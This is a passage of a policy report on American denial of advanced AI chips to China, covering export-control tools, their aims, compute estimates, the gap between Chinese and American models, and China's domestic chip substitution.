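# The Long-Run Effects of Denying Advanced Chips to a Rival State, and Policy Experiments under Uncertainty

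## What denying advanced chips means and what it is meant to achieve

Chip denial is a sustained policy of keeping a rival state from obtaining or using advanced computer chips, or from obtaining the machines that make them. The main case today is the American effort to restrict China, which began in 2018 with measures against individual companies and has covered the whole country since October 2022. The Netherlands, Japan and some other allies have joined in part. American officials have defended the policy for several reasons, including keeping chips out of weapons laboratories and preserving a lead in artificial intelligence (AI).

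Researchers can already measure some early effects, such as lost sales and delayed factories. The effects of a decade of denial are much harder to predict. A rival short of chips can train fewer AI models, but the shortage also gives it a reason to make its own chips. It may end up weaker than it would otherwise have been, stronger, or only delayed. Governments have to choose their rules before anyone knows the outcome. Chip denial is therefore an example of the wider policy problem of deciding when uncertainty about a measure is a reason to try it and revise it, and when it is a reason to hold back.

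### AI chips and the few firms that can make them

An AI model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and training or running it means multiplying and adding those numbers an enormous number of times. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel finishes far sooner than a laptop's general-purpose processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to draw images on screens, happened to have this layout. An AI chip is a processor designed for such parallel arithmetic. The best known are the data-centre GPUs of the American company Nvidia. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, sells a rival line called Ascend.

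Developers need many advanced chips. The compute, or amount of calculation, used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Individual chips improved far more slowly, so developers bought more of them and wired them together. The Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, may have had access to about 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips through a single agreement with Alibaba, according to a report cited in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a Congressional Research Service survey updated in December 2026. At that scale, the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves.

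Compute is also well suited to government restriction. Ansari lists three properties that it has and that data, algorithms and finished models lack. It is detectable, because large training runs draw a lot of power in buildings that are hard to hide. It is excludable, because sellers can refuse to supply the chips, whereas an algorithm can be emailed abroad. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count operations.

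Advanced chips can be denied to a country because so few companies sell them. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD design chips but don't manufacture them. Their engineers use specialised design software from a handful of suppliers. The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading products, and China's leading foundry is SMIC. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, which the foundry has to form on a piece of silicon a few centimetres across.

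A foundry makes chips by lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns require shorter wavelengths. The finest are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can produce some of the same patterns if the foundry exposes a layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process, though the labels no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip.

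The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with a stack of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Joining the two requires another specialised process, called advanced packaging. Analysts disagree about how much control Washington has over memory and packaging. In its *Secure Line Readout* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action named memory, packaging and logic chips (the processors themselves) as the components that will decide whether China catches up, and judged that the United States has little direct leverage over the first two. Other experts cited by the Congressional Research Service regard HBM as a key chokepoint. The Chinese government has reportedly pressed Washington to relax its HBM restrictions, which suggests that they have some effect.

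The United States is strong in chip design and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but foreign firms run the factories that make the most advanced chips, and the essential lithography machine is Dutch. *Balancing the Ledger*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the success of American controls will probably depend on bringing allies' rules into line with them. Otherwise, Washington needs a legal way to apply its rules directly to foreign companies.

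### What a government can withhold

The most obvious thing to withhold is the finished chip. A ban on chips takes effect quickly, since a buyer who planned to add ten thousand GPUs next year can no longer do so. But it is hard to enforce, because manufacturers make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them inside other equipment. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that chipmaking machines are easier to control because they are built in small numbers, heavy, and hard to transport, install and maintain.

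Withholding machines takes longer to have an effect than withholding chips, because a factory that already has its equipment keeps running. The loss appears when the owner wants to expand, move to a finer process or replace a worn part. For this reason the Dutch government's licensing rules cover servicing, spare parts and software updates for some DUV machines that ASML has already delivered, as well as new sales. Denying chips can also undermine the ban on equipment, because a country that cannot import good chips has more need of its own factories and so more reason to find a way round the ban.

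Remote access means renting the use of chips in a data centre in another country. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia without any chip entering China. This is convenient for the company, but its access can easily be cut off. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, reportedly signed a five-year lease in September 2026 to use Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, and Oracle reportedly cancelled it two months later under pressure from the Trump administration.

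### The legal tools

An export control is a legal rule that bans the sale of an item abroad or requires a government licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Whether a licensed sale is allowed depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", but the same item may be approved under "case-by-case review", in which officials weigh each application.

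The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses performance thresholds to define which chips a rule covers. Its main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips eligible for case-by-case review when exported from the United States to customers in China if they score below 21,000 and move data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls within those limits. Exporters must also show, among other things, that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers. The weakness of any threshold is that engineers can design chips to stay under it. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, the company cut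 the speed of the chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

The BIS Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. Suppliers need a licence to send US goods and technology to the foreign organisations on it. Because the list names specific organisations, a business can escape the restrictions when a listed company sells it. BIS listed Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to dealing with American suppliers.

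The US can apply its export controls to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan to a Chinese company's design and delivers it to that company. Neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. But TSMC's factory contains American machines, so US law can treat the chip as the direct product of American technology and require a US licence for the sale. BIS used the rule this way against Huawei in 2020. A separate provision, the de minimis rule, exempts many foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up less than a set share of them, typically between 10% and 25%.

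More recently, BIS has tied licences to where a customer has its headquarters. In May 2026 it reaffirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips go to a third country (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule on remote access that followed in November uses the same test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented computing to get round limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing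 performance. About 570 chips rated at 21,000 units each would reach that level, a small fraction of what Moonshot reportedly had from Alibaba.

### The October 2022 controls

Broad chip denial began on October 7, 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined most of these tools in one package. The package restricted chipmaking equipment, high-performance AI chips and computers containing those chips for the whole of China, and added a control on items bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also required licences for supplies to any factory in China making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, or flash storage chips with 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would consider those for foreign-owned factories case by case. American companies and citizens, including engineers,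 now needed a licence to support such production. BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules and tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) gives the thresholds and the timetable, which brought all the measures into force within two weeks. BIS invited public comment only after acting, and asked whether a broader or different scope would be better.

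### Four aims, four tests

The official reasons in 2022 were mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. BIS justified restricting the whole country by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of moving technology freely between civilian firms and the armed forces. If exporters cannot tell military customers from civilian ones, a rule that applies only to known military buyers will stop very few sales to the military.

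Controls with this aim succeed if Chinese weapons laboratories and security services cannot get the computing they need. That is hard to achieve because their needs may be modest next to those of a commercial AI company. CSIS reported that Chinese military and affiliated institutions were still buying restricted Nvidia chips in small batches after the controls took effect. Such purchases hardly affect China's total compute, but they may be enough for a laboratory that simulates missiles.

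Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out a broader aim three weeks before the controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he explained that the United States used to work on a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." BIS repeated the phrase in its public briefing on the new rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). In the same speech, Sullivan cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could also "impose costs on adversaries", which is close to treating the damage as a benefit in itself.

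Success here is measured by the size of the gap between the two countries, which depends on both of them. If American chip companies lose Chinese customers and cut their research budgets as a result, the lead can shrink even if China makes no progress, as CSIS has warned. The gap could also always be larger, so a government could never conclude from the results that it had done enough.

Buying time is a more modest goal. The Congressional Research Service describes "slowing" China's development of competitive capabilities as part of American policy, and Gina Raimondo, who was Commerce Secretary when the controls began, spoke of having achieved much of the plan in "five or six years". On this view, the policy would not necessarily have failed if China eventually caught up. Its success would depend on how long the delay lasted and what the United States did with it. At the outset, it was unclear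 whether the controls would cause a large delay. CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China in microelectronics "a hypothesis—nothing more".

The last aim, keeping China dependent on American chips, requires selling some of them to China. In July 2025, after the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip in China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the goal was to stay one step ahead of what China can build "so they keep buying our chips", and to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", Quartz reported. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted to withhold the best chips but take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). A complete ban cannot create dependence, which is measured by how much of China's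 AI work runs on American hardware.

In a letter of August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) sought both to keep China dependent on American chips and to limit its computing power. It proposed selling China only chips marginally better than the best it could make in quantity, while holding its total computing power to 10% of America's. The cap at least gives officials a number to check. Keeping China dependent is also difficult because China can refuse to buy the chips. As of November 2026, an estimated 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting approval from the Chinese government.

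The same outcome can count as a success under one of these aims and a failure under another. If by 2035 Chinese factories made AI chips four years behind the American ones, in numbers sufficient for the armed forces, and Chinese developers had stopped buying from Nvidia, the policy would have failed for anyone who wanted to limit military use or keep China dependent on American chips. Someone who wanted the largest possible lead would need to know how big the gap would have been without the restrictions, which analysts can only estimate. Someone who wanted to gain time would need the same estimate, and would also look at what had happened in Washington in the meantime. Since leaving office, Sullivan has written in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States "needs a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China.

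### How long is the long run?

The long run of a chip denial begins when the rival has had time to adjust, and the adjustments take different amounts of time. Stockpiles are the first to become inadequate, though a company that bought heavily before a ban can carry on for a short time almost as before. At the growth rate Ansari gives, leading training runs double in size every six months, so a cluster just large enough for one is too small by a factor of four after a year and by a factor of about a thousand after five. Factories take several years to build and bring up to full output, and longer if someone must first develop the machines for them. Research expertise takes longer still to shift, because a country that wants more lithography specialists has to wait for students to choose the subject, finish their training and learn the trade, although an existing team can rewrite its software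 for a different chip within months.

Any date for the start of the long run is somewhat arbitrary, but five years is near the minimum and a decade is safer. The October 2022 controls had been in place for four years by autumn 2026, still short of even Raimondo's five or six years.

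## How a chip shortage affects a rival's AI research

### How a shortage builds up

The compute that a country's companies can use in a given year is roughly

U = S − Q + I + D + L + R

S is the stock of chips they owned at the end of the previous year, and Q is the part they retire because chips break or cost too much to run. I is permitted imports, D is domestic output, and L is leakage (restricted chips that enter the country anyway). R is remote access, the computing they rent in other countries. Analysts often measure all of these in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

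Rented computing doesn't carry over to the next year, so next year's stock is U minus R. A country that has relied on foreign data centres loses that part of its compute as soon as the leases end, but chips its companies have bought, legally or not, keep working for years.

Suppose a country's companies want 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and can get only 60,000. Even if the rules stay the same, their shortfall grows from 40,000 after one year to 200,000 after five, minus any of the missing chips they would have retired by then.

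Purchases of AI chips grow so fast that old stocks soon matter very little. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the chips installed in the latest twelve months make up about 60% of the total. If a country stockpiled chips before a ban, two years later its stockpile would be only about a sixth of what it needed to keep pace. If it gets a tenth of each year's new chips, it will soon have about a tenth of the world's compute, whatever it started with. The same growth would let it recover quickly if it found a new supply.

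Chips also improve, so a ban with a fixed performance limit gets stricter every year. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which much AI training uses, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, chips become about eleven times faster in five years, so a buyer held to the old level would need about eleven chips to match one of a competitor's, plus the buildings, electricity and cables to run them. The speed at which chips exchange data with their memory doubled only about every 3.3 years, which makes it about three times faster after five years. Answering users' questions often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so older chips stay useful for running models long after they become inadequate for training the largest ones.

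A government can undo much of this by moving the threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that a recent loosening of the American rules would cut the gap between the best controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

### Where China's compute comes from

Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The writer Dan Wang also gives a ratio of seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine. A count by location leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so estimates like these can differ without any being wrong.

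Domestic chips are still a small part of China's total compute supply, since Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Beijing has delayed permitted imports as much as Washington has, by leaving H200 chips in Hong Kong waiting for its approval.

Leakage and remote access are both large. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure electric power, which is only a rough guide to computing capacity, but for comparison, the AI buildings at one of China's largest data centres have a capacity of about 0.29 gigawatts. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts remote access at the equivalent of about 1 million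 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the American rule on remote access in November, so the 2027 figure may already be far too high. Both are private estimates of business that the people involved have strong reasons to hide, and either could be badly wrong.

Prices also indicate how scarce the chips are. In November 2026 sellers in China were openly asking up to $3.4 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, five to six times the American price, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Anyone with enough money could apparently find one, but nobody would pay that much if the chips were plentiful. The average Chinese buyer pays a much smaller premium, because most of the chips Chinese companies use are older, domestic or rented. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*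 tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls.

Some of the gap would exist without controls, because Chinese companies have less money to spend. Brookings, a Washington think tank, blames both chip controls and limited capital for the shortage at Chinese laboratories. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent around a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips that year. A quarter of the budget at 1.6 times the price buys about a sixth of the compute, which is close to the measured ratio. These figures suggest that money is a bigger cause of the gap than the controls, though some of the missing spending may itself be an effect of the ban, because a company that can't get good chips has less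 reason to budget for them.

### Two projections to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects how two American policies would affect the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and steers Chinese demand for rented computing towards the big American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, Washington stops unlicensed remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

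| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030, Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x (peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Robust enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Enforcement doubles the compute gap in 2027, from 6x to 12x. If the American stock is about the same either way, enforcement removes roughly half of the compute Chinese firms would otherwise have that year by cutting off rented chips, smuggled chips and licensed H200s. A strict policy can therefore have a large effect within a year or so.

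By 2030 the gap depends mostly on how much Chinese factories produce. Under enforcement it is 17x if they produce little and 5x if they produce a lot, a wider spread than the choice of American policy creates when output is high. The projection varies Chinese output separately from American policy, but in reality one may influence the other. If strict enforcement pushes Chinese companies and officials to build the factories, and a lenient policy lets them delay, then the comparison should be between enforcement with fast growth and dealmaking with slow growth. Both give a gap of 5x in 2030. Enforcement would still have produced a much larger gap in 2027, which matters far more to someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive than to someone concerned with 2035.

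Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing advisers. It also thinks neither policy makes sense without closing the unregulated routes.

### From fewer chips to slower research

An AI laboratory uses its chips for several things at once, and a shortage forces it to choose among them. The most visible use is the large training run that produces a new model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) processed. A laboratory with a quarter of its competitor's chips can perform only a quarter as many operations in the same three months, so it usually does best to halve both the size of the model and the amount of text. It could instead extend the run to a year, but by then the competitor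 would have trained its next model.

Large runs also need many chips in one place. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia holds about 113,000 Ascend chips, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the buildings' power capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were probably inside. Only two other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Part of the difference comes from the chips themselves, because an Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100 and Nvidia's newest chip does about 2.5 times.

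Experiments matter at least as much as the final training run. Researchers try out new ideas on small models first, and most of the ideas fail. With fewer chips, they try fewer ideas or test them at sizes too small to show whether they will work in a large model. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates the size of this effect. America's nine-to-one advantage in compute is spread over more companies, so a leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide into parallel pieces. Those figures fit a rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the chips gives twice the speed. The estimate is an informed guess, and it assumes that the two laboratories' models are equally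 capable.

Users compete with researchers for the same chips. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate cited by Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Answering their questions takes computing that a laboratory could have used for experiments, but turning them away means losing revenue that could buy more chips. Chinese companies can relieve this part of the shortage most easily. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Tao, says that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's processors can already handle many such tasks. Foreign companies also help, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, the learned numbers needed to run them. Data centres full of American chips now serve these models to customers, as Bresnick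 (2026) describes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. A Chinese model can thus gain users abroad without using China's own chips.

The newest use of compute is to substitute for researchers. Models now write code and run experiments, so a laboratory with fewer chips also has less AI labour to develop its next model. Parrack points out that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). Whether AI will speed up AI research enough to make an early lead permanent is a separate and much more disputed question.

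A shortage may also lead some researchers to leave the country. Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly for the salaries and colleagues, but also because they get much more compute there. A ban on chips would then leave China with fewer people who know how to work without them. Wang doesn't say how many have moved for this reason.

### What Chinese developers say about it

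Chinese developers have been fairly open about the shortage. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University that computing power was China's biggest disadvantage and that American laboratories work with 10 to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking companies like OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, and one thought even that might be too optimistic. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had told an interviewer in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

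Lin's figure of ten to a hundred times is far higher than Parrack's 3.5. Lin may have been counting only the chips available to researchers rather than everything their employer owns, or comparing against only the largest American companies. Developers also have reasons to complain, since publicity about a shortage helps them when they ask Beijing for subsidies or Washington for licences. Still, admitting that their company is unlikely to catch up is poor advertising, and the admission fits the outside estimates.

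Commentators in the state press are less worried. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the *Global Times* that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", citing the cost of large training clusters. But he expected China to match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap enough for widespread use. On this view, a chip shortage hurts China's chances of building the best model much more than it hurts the wider economy.

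### Efficiency, weaker chips and imitation

A laboratory that can't get more compute can try to waste less of what it has. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent did this with Hunyuan-Large, a model released in November 2024. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, which American rules then allowed in China. The H20 was slower than the usual version of the H100, and its only real advantage was that it had more memory. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each token and so needs less computation for its size. Tencent also used lower-precision numbers, which take less memory and less time to multiply, and divided the model over many chips in a way that reduced the time they spent waiting for one another.

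Gupta and colleagues' evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that better software can defeat controls based on hardware thresholds. Hunyuan-Large did well against other models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, but that falls short of matching the best American models of the day. Most of the techniques also originated in the United States. Google introduced the 16-bit number format, and Microsoft wrote the software that divided the model. An American laboratory with five times the chips could use all the same techniques.

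*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of an efficiency gain. The "access effect" is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that every developer can get a better model from the compute it already has. Suppose one country has nine units of compute, its rival has one, and a new method halves the compute needed for any result. The rival can now build what used to take two units, and the leader can build what used to take eighteen. The rival has reached something previously out of its range, but the leader still has nine times as much effective compute. Efficiency gains can therefore defeat a policy of keeping a particular capability from a rival, such as the ability to find weaknesses in software, without ending the leader's advantage.

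The argument holds only if the leader also learns the method and has a good use for the extra compute. The rival can catch up if it keeps its best methods secret or if performance on some task reaches a ceiling. A shortage may also make a laboratory better at saving compute than one that has never needed to, although competitors can adopt its methods once they are public.

Imitation is another way to save compute. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The strong model's owner has already run the experiments, so the imitator gets part of the result with much less compute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has urged Washington to tighten the chip rules and disrupt distillation by Chinese laboratories. It has an obvious commercial interest, since it sells the models they copy. Parrack, who wants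 American laboratories to slow down, shares the concern and warns that distillation or theft could wipe out much or all of the American lead. Distillation is less useful to a country that wants to get ahead, because it requires a better model to copy.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek remains the best-known case of a company doing well with restricted chips. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's export-compliant H800s. Its technical report put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. That figure excluded the earlier research and experiments, where a chip shortage does much of its damage. In a composite of four benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems in writing before it answers.

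The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence against chip denial than it looked at the time. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s, but each chip did the arithmetic of AI training about as fast as an H100. DeepSeek showed that good engineers could work around slow links, but not that they could manage without good processors. BIS banned H800 exports to China in October 2023, by which time DeepSeek and others had been able to buy the chips for months.

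At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still behind the best American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, while the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. *How far behind are open models?*, a benchmark study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones was smallest around the release of R1. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, a commenter's comparison put it level with several American models from November 2025. The study's author agreed, but had expected V4-Pro to narrow the gap more. V4-Pro does give China one new advantage, because published software supports running it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

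### How far behind Chinese models are now

Most measurements of the gap in AI capability compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with America. They are still a fair guide to the national gap, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, but they omit any better models that Chinese companies keep private.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. At their releases,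 R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind.

Raschka's index puts Chinese models closer to the frontier in late 2026 than at the time of R1, while the LessWrong study, made some months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, puts them closest at R1. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. The LessWrong study put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A laboratory can prepare its model for a public test, and questions from such tests also get into training data by accident. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who follows open models, similarly observes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

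Other general measures fall between these figures. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its index between January and May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap by the length of task a model can complete and found 4.4 months, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

Chinese models are further behind in hacking and computer security. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber measure, and it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months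 that the institute measured for the open models of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Why a large compute gap produces a small model gap

A lead of a few months seems small for a country with seven or nine times the compute. Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their makers had. One reason is that no laboratory has all of its country's chips. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips in a single project and the United States didn't, the Chinese project could catch up or even lead, despite China's much smaller national total.

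Time also reduces the effect, because a laggard's compute keeps growing and the compute needed for any given result keeps falling. If the leader has k times the compute, the laggard's supply grows by a factor g each year, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor a each year, then the laggard reaches the leader's present level after

T = ln k ÷ ln(g × a) years.

If the compute ratio between leading laboratories is 3.5, as Parrack has it, compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and methods improve threefold a year, the delay is about seven and a half months. Doubling the compute gap adds only about four months, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the gap. The calculation assumes that both sides learn of new methods at the same time and that growth continues. A ban that cut the laggard's growth would lengthen the delay further. Measured gaps are shorter, at three or four months. Distillation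 and preparation for public tests could explain the difference, or the assumed rates could be wrong.

A benchmark also tests only one copy of a model. Two countries can have equally good models while one has the chips to run nine times as many copies for customers, researchers or soldiers. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic but not memory, the links between chips or how well the software uses them. A national compute total also includes chips that aren't used for frontier research. Neither benchmarks nor compute totals cover unreleased models. Raschka notes that some may have reached the published scores earlier in private, in which case the true American lead is longer than 93 days.

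The latest restrictions are too recent to have affected any of these figures. Cottier and Bye assume about four months between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre, and training a model takes months more. Kimi K3.1 Pro and its competitors therefore date from a time when Chinese companies could still easily rent American chips abroad. Forecasters expect the gap to grow. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen it through 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible gap of up to nine months.

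## How a rival replaces the chips it can no longer buy

A country that can't buy enough chips can make its own, but that takes far longer than rewriting software to use less compute. Whether denial weakens China or only delays it depends largely on how quickly Chinese factories can replace Nvidia and TSMC.

### From an unreliable supplier to a domestic industry

Companies can start replacing foreign technology before they lose access to it. In April 2018 the United States restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and other Chinese companies, including the memory maker YMTC, saw that they could be next. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked full time in 2019 on reducing the company's dependence on American technology, although no significant American control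 applied to YMTC.

Domestic customers then have to accept worse products, which decades of Chinese industrial policy had failed to make them do. Officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies mostly preferred foreign ones because they were better, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. A company that switches alone falls behind its competitors, but a ban takes the better chips away from all of them at once, so none falls behind the others by switching. This works only if the ban keeps the better chips out, and Chinese AI laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, as Epoch AI notes.

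The new sales pay for learning. Extra orders are very profitable because a chip factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese analysis of SMIC's accounts, calculates that depreciation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by $184 million from the previous quarter while costs fell slightly. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes the same advantage across Chinese industry, where strong demand in a protected home market lets companies cut costs, pay for research and justify bigger factories.

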